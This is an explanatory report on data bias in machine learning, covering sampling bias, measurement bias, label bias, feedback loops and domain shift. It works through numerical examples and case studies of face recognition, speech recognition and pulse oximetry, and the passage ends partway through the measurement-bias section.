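# Five Kinds of Data Bias in Machine Learning: Sampling, Measurement, Labels, Feedback Loops and Domain Shift

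## How data shape a model's errors, and five places where bias enters

Data bias in machine learning is a systematic fault in the examples a computer program learns from. It can make the program wrong far more often for some groups than for others, even when the program does well on average. Hospitals, banks, employers and courts use these programs to estimate who is ill, who will repay a loan, who suits a job and who will be arrested again, so the errors affect individual people.

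*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) describes more than 40 sources of bias, and *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) analyses 30 types. Five questions cover most of the entries that concern data: who is in the sample, how they were measured, how their cases were labelled, whether the system's own outputs come back as new data, and whether the system is used in a setting like the one it was trained in.

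### From examples to a fitted model

In supervised learning, a developer gives a computer many past cases. Each case has features, which are the facts available at the time of prediction, and a label, which is the answer to predict. For a bank, the features might be an applicant's income, property and credit history, and the label might be whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan. The computer searches for a function f, called a model, that turns the features into a good guess at the label.

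Infinitely many functions match any given set of cases perfectly, as Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) point out in *Bias in Machine Learning*, but most of them fail on new cases. The developer therefore limits the search to one family of functions, such as straight lines or neural networks of a certain size. Engineers call this restriction inductive bias. Every learning method needs some of it, and it has nothing to do with prejudice, though the shared word often causes confusion.

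Training is the search within that family for the f with the smallest loss, a number for how badly the guesses miss. The most common loss adds up the squared differences between guess and label. Dividing by the number of cases n gives the average:

average loss = (1/n) × sum over all cases of (f(features) − label)²

Let A be the group a person belongs to, X the person's true characteristics and Y the true outcome. Training uses only X*, the recorded features, and Y*, the recorded label. For example, X might be an applicant's actual income and X* the figure on the form, while Y might be whether a patient had a heart attack and Y* the diagnosis in the hospital's records. A model with a tiny average loss reproduces the records well, but it is right about people only where the records are right.

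The averaging matters too. Suppose the sample contains two groups with shares p₁ and p₂, and f has average losses L₁ and L₂ on them. Then:

average loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂

If the two groups' shares are 90% and 10%, a change to f that lowers L₁ by 1 point and raises L₂ by 8 points still lowers the total by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points, so the search accepts it, even if nobody intends this. This trade-off arises only when no function in the family suits both groups. But a small group can get worse predictions even without it, because having fewer cases makes f's predictions for its members less certain.

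The training population is the people or cases the training data actually came from. The use population is the people or cases on which somebody uses the finished model. Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, give the example of 1,000 cases, with 600 for training, 100 for choosing between candidate models and 300 for the final test. The 300 test cases give a fair idea of how f does on unseen people from the training population. They are a poor guide to how it does on a use population that differs from the training population, and a systematic recording error affects all 1,000 cases, including those used for testing.

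### Counting errors group by group

A model answering a yes-or-no question can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a real case it misses, and a false positive is a non-case it flags. The false negative rate is the share of real cases missed, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases flagged. People weigh the two errors differently depending on their role. A loan applicant who would have repaid worries about a mistaken refusal, while the lender worries more about approving someone who will default. The group error gap is the difference in one stated error rate between two groups.

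Take an invented test of a disease detector on 10,000 people, with a tenth of each group ill.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 810 | 50 | 860 |
| Ill and missed | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Healthy but flagged | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 7,776 | 864 | 8,640 |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% | 14% |
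| False positive rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The detector is right about 9,500 people out of 10,000, but it misses one in ten ill people in group 1 and one in two in group 2, a gap of 40 percentage points in the false negative rate. Accuracy differs much less between the groups (95.4% against 91.4%) because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one in both groups, so even a detector that never flagged anybody would be 90% accurate.

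Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call a table of results broken down by group the most useful ethical document a developer can produce. That seems about right, provided that someone picks the right groups and the right rate. Maghool and Ceravolo note that the choice of subgroups determines which differences are visible.

Many models output a risk rather than a yes or no, and someone then sets the threshold for acting on it. Such a model is calibrated if its risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the cases it assigns a risk of 30% turn out positive. A well-calibrated model can still have high error rates. A model that assigned every person in the table a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but at any threshold above 10% it would miss every ill person.

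An auditor rarely has the true value Y, so all of these figures usually have to be calculated by counting errors against the recorded value Y*. If Y* is wrong more often for one group, the audit will also be wrong more often for that group.

### Five places where bias enters

The life of a data set runs roughly as follows:

people with A, X and Y → selection into the sample → recording of X as X* and assignment of Y* → fitting of f → use of f in some place and time → decisions that shape the next round of data

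Each of the five biases enters at one step. S = 1 means that a person is included in the training data, and P(Y* | Y, A) is the probability of the recorded label Y* given the true outcome Y and the group A.

- Sampling bias arises at selection: the data hold no people, or too few, with certain values of A, X or Y, or the chance that S = 1 depends on Y.
- Measurement bias arises when somebody records the features: P(X* | X, A) depends on A, so the same true characteristics produce different records in different groups.
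- Label bias arises when somebody or something assigns the answer: P(Y* | Y, A) depends on A, so the same true outcome receives different labels.
- A feedback loop arises after use: the outputs of f change S, X* or Y* in the next round, and developers refit f on the result.
- Domain shift arises when the setting changes: X and Y occur with different frequencies in the use population, or P(Y | X) is different there.

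In both sampling bias and domain shift, a model is trained on a population that differs from the one it is used on, but the causes are different. If a model for use in Boston is trained on a health survey that misses the poorer half of the city, the problem is sampling bias. Training the model on a complete survey of Boston and then using it in Indianapolis is an example of domain shift.

### The smile detector and the job-candidate scorer

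Different kinds of bias can produce the same symptom, an error gap between groups, but a remedy that works for one may fail for another. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with a story about two co-workers. An engineer building a system to detect smiles in photographs notices a higher false negative rate for women. She collects more images of women until the sexes are equally represented, and performance on women improves. Her colleague has a data set of job candidates rated by human assessors, and his model is much less likely to predict that a woman is suitable. He also adds data on many more women, but the model's behaviour does not change.

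The story is a thought experiment, and the 2021 version replaces the smile detector with a heart-attack detector. With squared loss and enough data, the best f predicts the average of Y* among cases with the same X*. Suppose assessors approve 80% of well-qualified men and 50% of equally qualified women. A model that can distinguish the men from the women will predict 0.8 for the men and 0.5 for the women. With 1,000 such women in the data, the estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it has a standard error of about half a point. The colleague's extra data therefore give him a more precise estimate of his assessors' prejudice. Deleting the column for sex may not help him either, because other features correlated with sex can serve as proxies.

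Suresh and Guttag describe the same point with three functions: s selects people from the population, r turns X into recorded features, and t turns Y into recorded labels. Collecting data from more people changes s. This fixes the smile detector, where s was the fault, assuming r and t were acceptable. It can't fix the candidate scorer, because every new candidate passes through the same t. The colleague needs a different label, perhaps later performance in the job, though a supervisor's appraisal of performance may carry the same prejudice. Similarly, changing the labels would not fix a shortage of women's faces.

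Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, drawing on older work on bias in research, define bias as systematic error that, unlike random error, does not shrink as the sample grows. According to the 2019 framework, purely random recording errors cancel out given enough data. This is true of random errors in a numerical label but not in features, because random noise in X* flattens the estimated relation between X and Y however large the sample is.

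### How other classifications divide the ground

Suresh and Guttag's 2019 list has six sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. The 2021 version adds learning bias. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Special Publication 1270 of the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) instead divide bias into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions, statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from processing, and human bias comes from errors in people's thinking.

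| Suresh and Guttag's term | Place among the five kinds | Category in Schwartz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | None; the records are correct | Systemic |
| Representation | Sampling bias, or domain shift if place or time changes | Statistical |
| Measurement | Measurement bias in X*, label bias in Y* | Statistical |
| Aggregation | None; the fault lies in the choice of f | No entry |
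| Learning (2021 only) | None; the fault lies in how training proceeds | No entry |
| Evaluation | Sampling, measurement or label bias in the test data | Statistical |
| Deployment | None, unless the decisions return as data | Human |
| No entry | Feedback loop | Statistical |

Historical bias is the most contested row. It arises when sampling and recording are perfect but the problem lies in the world itself. In 2018 women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Suresh and Guttag count the possible harm as bias and leave the judgement to the people affected. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski do not call it bias, because they treat a real, well-studied difference between populations as a fact about them, however unfair. The first pair compares the data with the world as somebody would like it,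 and the second with the world as it is. Maghool and Ceravolo are surely right that "biased" has no meaning until one names the reference. This report defines its five kinds of bias against the truth about the use population, so historical bias falls outside them. Better records will not remove it. Suresh and Guttag instead suggest deliberate over- or under-sampling, which means accepting a sample that no longer matches the world.

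Whether a bias is historical bias or label bias depends on what Y is. Hellström and colleagues classify a bank's past loan decisions as historical bias because no annotator labeled them. If the bank wants to predict what its officers would have decided, those decisions are correct labels. If it wants to predict who would repay, they are a Y* that may differ from Y more for some groups, and the bias is label bias.

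Aggregation bias arises when P(Y | X) differs between groups and a developer fits a single f to everyone. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. Suppose a given reading corresponds to a 20% risk of some complication in one group and a 40% risk in another group of the same size. A single model without A assigns 30% to both. This is calibrated for the two groups together but wrong by ten percentage points in each, and doubling the data does not change it. The remedy is to change f, either by using separate or linked models for the groups or by finding a representation of the data in which the relation is the same for both. Making predictions blind to group membership, a popular approach to fairness, does not help.

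Learning bias comes from choices made in training. For instance, a model shrunk to save memory can lose accuracy on rare kinds of case first, which worsens the effect of having little data on them. Evaluation bias can leave such a failure undetected. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common face benchmarks, so software could fail on them without lowering its score much. Deployment bias arises later, when the model is in use, for example when a judge decides the length of a sentence using a score meant to predict reoffending.

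Schwartz and colleagues' three categories serve their aim of getting developers to look beyond data and code, but are less help in choosing a repair. For example, they class an assessor's prejudice against women as a human bias, but it reaches the model through the labels, and their glossary has no entry for label bias (they define "annotator reporting bias" as reliance on automation). Papers also define the same term differently. Schwartz and colleagues restrict representation bias to non-random sampling, while Suresh and Guttag also apply the term when a group makes up 5% of the population and even a perfect random sample includes too few of its members for a model to learn from.

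Suresh and Guttag do not give feedback its own category, but they note that the whole process is cyclic and mention a feedback loop as one possible consequence of measurement bias. Later work describes how loops create or strengthen the other biases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) links loops that affect who enters the data to representation bias, loops that affect recorded features or outcomes to measurement bias, and loops that change people themselves to historical bias. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a system's own outputs amplify representation bias when they enter its training data and reinforce evaluation bias when they enter its test data. Although feedback could be classed under these other biases, one reason to keep it separate is that a single correction of the data may not last, because the next round can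 bring the fault back.

The five kinds of bias overlap, and Suresh and Guttag say that their own categories are not mutually exclusive. They describe a factory that counts workers' errors at several sites but watches one site more closely, so it finds more errors there. This is label bias if the count stands for quality of work. When managers respond by watching that site even more closely, the label bias becomes a feedback loop. Arrest records have a similar problem, and researchers classify them differently. Suresh and Guttag treat arrest as a faulty measurement of crime, while Hellström and colleagues discuss inflated arrest counts in heavily policed areas under sampling bias. In the five-way division, arrest is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Where a model also uses prior arrests as a feature, the same uneven policing distorts X*.

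## Sampling bias: who is missing from the data

People end up in a data set because they live near a clinic, can afford a phone or live in the same country as a photographer. If such circumstances leave some people out, a model can go wrong for them in three ways. It may have too few of their cases to learn from, it may fit a larger group better than it fits them, or it may learn the wrong rate for an outcome because the chance of being included depends on that outcome, which a larger sample would not correct.

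### Too few examples

Suppose a group's error rate depends on the number n of its members in the training data as follows:

error rate = 5% + 1/√n

More data can't reduce the error rate below 5%, perhaps because the features carry too little information about the outcome. A group with 10,000 cases has an error rate of 5% + 1% = 6%, and a group with 400 cases has an error rate of 5% + 5% = 10%. Both groups follow the same curve, so the gap of four percentage points comes entirely from the difference in the number of cases.

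Halving the part of the error rate above the floor takes four times as many cases. The smaller group would reach 7.5% with 1,600 cases and would need all 10,000 to reach 6%. But the first cases added lower its error rate the most. If a developer with room for 10,400 cases replaces 600 members of the large group with 600 of the small one, the large group's error rate rises from 6% to 6.03% and the small group's falls from 10% to 8.2%.

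To find out what such curves look like in practice, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, trained models on many subsets of five data sets, varying both the total size and the mix of two groups. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss of group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of cases from group g, n is the number from both groups together, and δ is the floor. The other letters are constants that they estimated for each group. Adding a case from group g shrinks both the term with n_g and the term with n, while adding one from the other group shrinks only the term with n. The higher p is, the faster the term with n_g falls as the group's cases accumulate. The invented curve above has σ = 1, p = 1/2 and τ = 0. The last two columns below follow from the estimated constants.

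| Task | Group | Fitted p | Fall in the group's own term with ten times as many of its cases | Do the other group's cases help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing in the picture move by air or land? | Animals | 0.47 | 66% | Hardly |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 37% | Hardly |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Under 55 | 0.13 | 26% | Yes |
| Will a student earn an online certificate? | Less educated | 0.14 | 28% | Yes |
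| How many stars does a book review give? | History books | 0.074 | 16% | Yes |
| Is a person's income above $50,000? | Women | 0.018 | 4% | Yes |

Ten times as many animal pictures would remove about two thirds of the error on animals, but ten times as many women would barely improve predictions of women's incomes, presumably because most of what a model learns from men's census records also applies to women. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different constants can fit the same data, so the table is better evidence that tasks differ than a guide to how much buying particular data would help. It is still a reason to check, before paying for more cases from a group, whether the model needs cases from that group in particular.

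About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, according to Suresh and Guttag. Developers trained a generation of image classifiers on this data set. The Indian share is some 25,000 pictures, or about 25 for each of the 1,000 categories if spread evenly. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from India and Pakistan, for example, than on pictures of Western ones.

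How should a developer divide a sample of fixed size? If the aim is the lowest average loss over the whole population, the best division is the one at which an extra case lowers that average equally whichever group it comes from. Write γ_g for a group's share of the population and α_g for its share of the sample. When p is the same for all groups, the condition gives

α_g proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

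In the invented example, suppose the small group makes up 400/10,400 = 3.8% of the population. With p = 1/2 and equal σ, the formula gives it 10.5% of the sample, or about 1,090 cases instead of 400. So even a developer who cares only about average performance, not the gap between groups, should over-sample the minority. This contradicts the common excuse that neglecting a small group is at least efficient. Rolf and colleagues prove the result for any group no larger than an equal share of the population, if the groups have the same σ and p, though their own fits show that p often differs between groups.

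They also tested this in practice, using 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books to estimate the curves and choose the mix for a larger sample that should minimise the loss of the worse-served group. On average, this beat both an equal split and a split by population share, without raising the overall loss. However, a pilot of that size can show which group to sample more heavily, but hardly by how much. For a new sample of 40,000, ten different pilot samples led to recommended shares for one group that ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

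### One function for two groups

Training can also accept a large loss in a small group for a small gain in a large one, as the formula for the average loss showed. Unlike a shortage of cases, this can persist with millions of cases from everybody. (Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise.)

Suppose a crude model recommends the same dose of a drug to every patient. Patients in group 1, who make up 90% of the sample, need 10 mg, and those in group 2, the other 10%, need 20 mg. The dose with the smallest average squared loss is the overall mean, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 mg, which is 1 mg too high for group 1 and 9 mg too low for group 2.

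Sampling equal numbers from each group would move the dose to 15 mg, which is wrong by 5 mg for everybody. The average squared loss over the population would rise from 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9 to 25. Balancing the sample therefore closes the gap between the groups but makes the dose less accurate for group 1. As with aggregation bias, separate models for the groups would avoid this tradeoff.

Developers can also change what the training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group, which in the example again leads to 15 mg. When Rolf and colleagues tried GDRO on the pictures of animals and vehicles and on the skin lesions, it lowered the groups' losses more than drawing scarce cases more often did. Where one group was very scarce, GDRO sometimes lowered the average loss as well. Giving scarce cases more weight had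 little effect on the certificate and income models and made the book review model worse. The effect may have been small for certificates and income because those models were random forests, which are flexible enough to fit different groups differently.

All these methods helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training data, and their advantage shrank once the data had a good mix of groups. Adding group membership as a feature could even hurt a scarce group, probably because the model then had to learn patterns specific to that group from very few examples.

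### When inclusion depends on the outcome

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 100 people with a persistent cough, and 20 people in each group have the disease that the cough can indicate. Doctors refer everyone in group A to the hospital whose records will become the training data. In group B, they refer all 20 people with the disease but only 40 of the 80 without it, perhaps because patients in this group pay for the visit and those with a mild cough stay home.

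| People with the cough | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20 | 20 |
| Well | 80 | 80 |
| Ill and referred | 20 | 20 |
| Well and referred | 80 | 40 |
| Rate of illness in the records | 20/100 = 20% | 20/60 = 33% |

Nobody has mismeasured or mislabelled a patient. The hospital simply never sees 40 well people. With S = 1 for a person who enters the data, Bayes' rule gives the rate in the records:

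P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) × P(Y = 1 | X) / P(S = 1 | X)

For group B this is 1 × 0.2 / (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33. In odds, the true 1 to 4 is multiplied by the ratio of an ill person's chance of referral to a well person's, which is 1/0.5 = 2, giving 1 to 2. The rate is wrong because inclusion in the data depends on Y. If ill and well people with the cough had the same chance of referral, the multiplier would be 1, and the rate would be right on average even if only one in ten members of group B reached the hospital. Low inclusion would only make the estimate less precise.

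With 60 people from group B, the standard error of the recorded rate is about 6 percentage points. With 6,000 it is 0.6 points, and the estimate stays close to 33%. Suppose the hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. It will treat everybody in group B who has the cough, including 80 well people, and nobody in group A, although the two groups are equally ill. Held-back test cases came through the same referrals, so their recorded rate is also 33%.

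This kind of selection is common in medicine. Suresh and Guttag mention that data on a condition may exist only for patients whose cases someone considered serious enough for further screening. The direction of the error depends on who stays away. If the ill people in group B had been the ones who stayed home, the recorded rate would have been too low, and a model would have missed them.

### Importance weighting and the people it cannot reach

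The standard repair for an unbalanced sample is importance weighting, which counts each training example more or less so that the sample imitates the use population. Let z stand for a kind of case, meaning a combination of group, features and outcome. Let P(z) be its share of the use population, Q(z) its share of the sample and L(z) the model's loss on it. The developer wants the average loss over the use population but has only the sample. Multiplying and dividing by Q(z) connects them:

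sum of P(z) × L(z) = sum of Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × L(z)

The right-hand side is an average over the sample, with each case weighted by P(z)/Q(z). This weight equals P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | z), so a case that had half the usual chance of inclusion counts double. In the cough example, each well person from group B should count twice as much as an ill one, so the rate becomes 20 / (20 + 2 × 40) = 20%, which is correct.

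The weights must match how people were actually selected. A developer who notices only that group B has 60 people instead of 100 might count each of them 100/60 times. That corrects the group's size but leaves its rate at 33%, because ill and well people get the same weight. To find the right weights, the hospital must know how many well people stayed at home, which it can't learn from the records of those who came. It would need a survey, or tests of some patients chosen at random.

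Weighting also can't add information to a sample. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 1% of a sample of 10,000, its 100 members each get a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10. One unusual member then influences the model as much as ten people with a weight of 1. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the weighted sample is equivalent to about 5,500 equally weighted cases for estimating an overall average. Rolf and colleagues prove a related result: for a given target, a better-chosen mix of groups with matching weights gives an estimate with the same expected value and less variance.

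For people with no chance of inclusion, P(S = 1 | z) is zero, so the weight is undefined, and the sample contains none of them to weight. In a hypothetical example, a health app collects data on falls among people over 70, half of whom have no smartphone. Each year, 10% of smartphone owners and 20% of the others fall, so the true rate is 15%. Weighting by age can make older owners count more, but the estimate for the over-70s stays at 10%. This estimate assumes that people without smartphones fall as often as owners, which cannot be checked with the data. Without that assumption, we can only say that the true rate is between 5%, if no one without a smartphone falls, and 55%, if everyone without one does.

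### Face classification and face recognition

Outsiders who test commercial systems seldom know what data the developers used, so they can measure an error gap but have to infer its cause. In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial programs that guess a person's sex. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Citing a follow-up audit, Rolf and colleagues note that companies responded by collecting more data for the groups on which their programs had done poorly, and that this often raised overall accuracy too. If a gap narrows after a company adds data, that is better evidence that the original data had too few examples than the gap alone, though the company may have changed other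 things at the same time.

Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising the person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that people often cite studies of the first task as evidence against face recognition, which those studies did not test. A recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program reports a match. A false positive is a reported match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

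Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police, visa, immigration and border files. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates mostly differed by factors of less than 3. With good-quality application photographs, false positives were most frequent among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least frequent among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

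NIST did not train the algorithms or try to explain the gaps, but one of its results bears on the cause. The pattern reversed for some algorithms from Chinese developers, which produced few false positives for East Asian faces, sometimes fewer than for white faces. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, algorithms from everywhere should have had trouble with them. The reversal fits the idea that developers train on the faces most available to them, but the evidence is indirect because a developer's location is only a proxy for what its training data contains.

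False negatives followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in police photographs, which were taken under standard conditions. In border photographs, which were taken in a hurry, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Grother and colleagues link the difference to image quality, which makes it more a measurement problem than a sampling problem.

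NIST still tests new algorithms, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test that searches for 858,098 photographs in a gallery of about 350,000 people. Its examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Such large differences between algorithms on the same photographs suggest that developers can avoid much of the problem.

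Part of a gap in searches comes from the gallery. Every additional member of a group in it is another chance of a false match. If the algorithm compares the photograph with each entry separately, and false matches mostly stay within a group, then

false positive rate of a search ≈ number of the group's members in the gallery × false match rate per comparison

NIST's gallery held 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. Dividing by these numbers reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold per comparison and raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold, so the two gaps are similar in size. The formula is only an approximation, and it fails for algorithms that search in other ways.

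Comparing two photographs at a time avoids the complication. In these comparisons, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, even though the pictures were well-lit portraits. NIST now says such gaps arise because developers do not train on diverse data and do not train their algorithms to equalise false positives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says more cautiously that under-representation in the training images can cause them. This is the informed opinion of people who have tested hundreds of algorithms, but nobody has yet shown it by retraining those algorithms on different faces.

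British police run an estimated 25,000 searches a month of the Police National Database for faces from CCTV, phones and doorbells. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm they use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% combines very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%), so about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database still returned a match.

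These rates applied at a lower threshold setting, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A lower threshold produces more candidates and more false positives. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known about the bias for over a year and had argued successfully against a measure to reduce it, after complaining that the measure yielded fewer potential suspects. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data regulator's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. Two police and crime commissioners said in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police seemed to have deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it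 says has no statistically significant bias.

The MCTD reports that an earlier test by the same laboratory, of live face recognition in London, found no significant differences by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above. But false positives are rare at a strict setting, and a test that produces only a handful can easily miss a difference between groups. Neither British test shows which faces the developers trained on. A stricter threshold reduces the harm whatever the cause, but it also means the system misses more suspects.

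### Wrongful arrests after a face match

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to his complaint, the department's own policy treats a match only as a lead.

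A woman from Tennessee makes a similar accusation against police in North Dakota. She spent six months in custody, and her complaint says that officers relied on a facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). She is suing for $10 million (ABC News, 2026, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*).

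Cases like these show that false matches occur and that some officers act on them without proper checks, but they are poor evidence about training data. In many investigations police set no threshold, and the program returns a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, whether or not the culprit is among them. Grother and colleagues point out that every search for a person missing from the database then produces false candidates, so a difference between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matters. The result depends on how well the officer judges the list, and studies have found that people often judge such lists badly.

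The list also depends on whose photographs the police hold. Suppose an algorithm has the same false match rate, 1 in 10 million, for two groups, and a police gallery contains 100,000 members of one and 400,000 of the other. By the formula above, a search for someone who is not in the gallery will produce a false match about 1% of the time if the person belongs to the smaller group and about 4% of the time if they belong to the larger. Training the algorithm on balanced data would not remove this gap.

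A dozen cases don't give a rate either, because nobody has published how many searches police ran on each group and how many led to an arrest. The cases are also a sample selected by outcome. The public hears of a false match when an innocent person has an alibi, a lawyer and a reporter willing to cover the story, but seldom when someone pleads guilty or an officer discards the match in time.

### Speech, accents and languages

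Speech recognition allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can have different people say the same words. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so grammar and vocabulary could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the acoustic part of the systems, which links sounds to words, and recommended training on more African American speech. They had good evidence that the fault was in the acoustic part. A lack of recordings is a plausible cause, but only the companies could have tested that. *AI can't hear everyone equally* (Axios, 2025) reported that major systems still made far more errors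 for Black speakers than for white speakers.

Newer models answer spoken questions directly, and they can treat speakers differently even when they understand the words. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) kept the wording of questions constant, varied the accent, and had another language model judge the answers. In head-to-head comparisons, answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The difference was in how helpful the advice was, since 88% of comparisons on respectfulness ended in a tie. When answers were instead ranked by picking the best and worst in a set, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The effect is therefore not firmly established, and its size varied between models.

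Even a firm result of this kind wouldn't establish the cause. The models might misrecognize words spoken in an Eastern European accent because the training data has too few recordings of it. Or they might recognize the words correctly but have learned, from a large sample of other people's conversations, to give these speakers poorer answers. An experimenter can rule out sound as the cause by pairing identical audio with different faces. If the answers still differ in quality, collecting more recordings of accented speech wouldn't fix that gap.

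For languages, the link between the amount of data and the error rate is much clearer. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio, divided very unevenly among languages. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) compared Whisper's word error rate in each language with the hours of training audio in that language. The error rate roughly halved with every sixteenfold increase in hours. In the notation used above, this corresponds to p = 1/4, which is between the values for skin lesions and animal pictures. On a logarithmic scale, hours accounted for 83% of the variation in error rate between languages. Whisper did worse in some languages, such as Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, than their hours predicted, perhaps because they share less with the languages that dominate the data.

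Adding a little speech data can therefore substantially improve a model's accuracy in languages it has barely been trained on. For example, further training on a modest amount of speech in three Nigerian languages cut a recent model's word error rate by up to about half. At the rate Whisper improved with more data, halving the error rate takes another 150 hours of audio for a language that has 10 hours, and another 150,000 for one that has 10,000.

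## Measurement bias: instruments and records that err more for some people

More audio helps a speech recogniser because the recordings are roughly accurate. But if an instrument reads too high for one group, or a hospital tests that group less often, a model can fail that group no matter how many of its members are in the data.

A recorded feature can be written as

X* = X + b_A + e

where X is the true value, b_A is an offset shared by everyone in group A, and e is a random error that averages zero.

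Random error weakens whatever relation the model is trying to learn. Suppose patients' true blood oxygen saturation varies with a standard deviation (SD) of 4 points, the random error has an SD of 2, and each lost point of saturation raises the risk of transfer to intensive care by 3 percentage points. The model learns a smaller effect:

learned slope = true slope × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(e)) = 3 × 16/(16 + 4) = 2.4

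A very low reading is often partly due to random error, so patients with such readings are, on average, less ill than they appear. If the random error is equally large in every group, predictions become less precise for everyone, but this doesn't create a gap between groups.

Now suppose the oximeter reads 2 points too high for group 2, which makes up a tenth of the patients, and group membership is not one of the model's inputs. The two groups are equally ill, but the average predicted risk is 0.5 points too high for group 1 and 4.2 points too low for group 2. If the groups were the same size, each error would be 2.3 points. If the developer adds group membership as a feature, the model can learn to subtract the offset, provided the outcomes are recorded correctly for both groups.

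An offset causes the most wrong decisions when true values are near a threshold. For example, suppose patients have a true saturation of 90, an alarm sounds below 92, and readings have a random error with an SD of 2. Without an offset, the alarm misses the 16% of patients whose readings are at least one SD too high. With an offset of +2, the readings centre on 92 and the alarm misses 50%.

### How two colours of light become an oxygen reading

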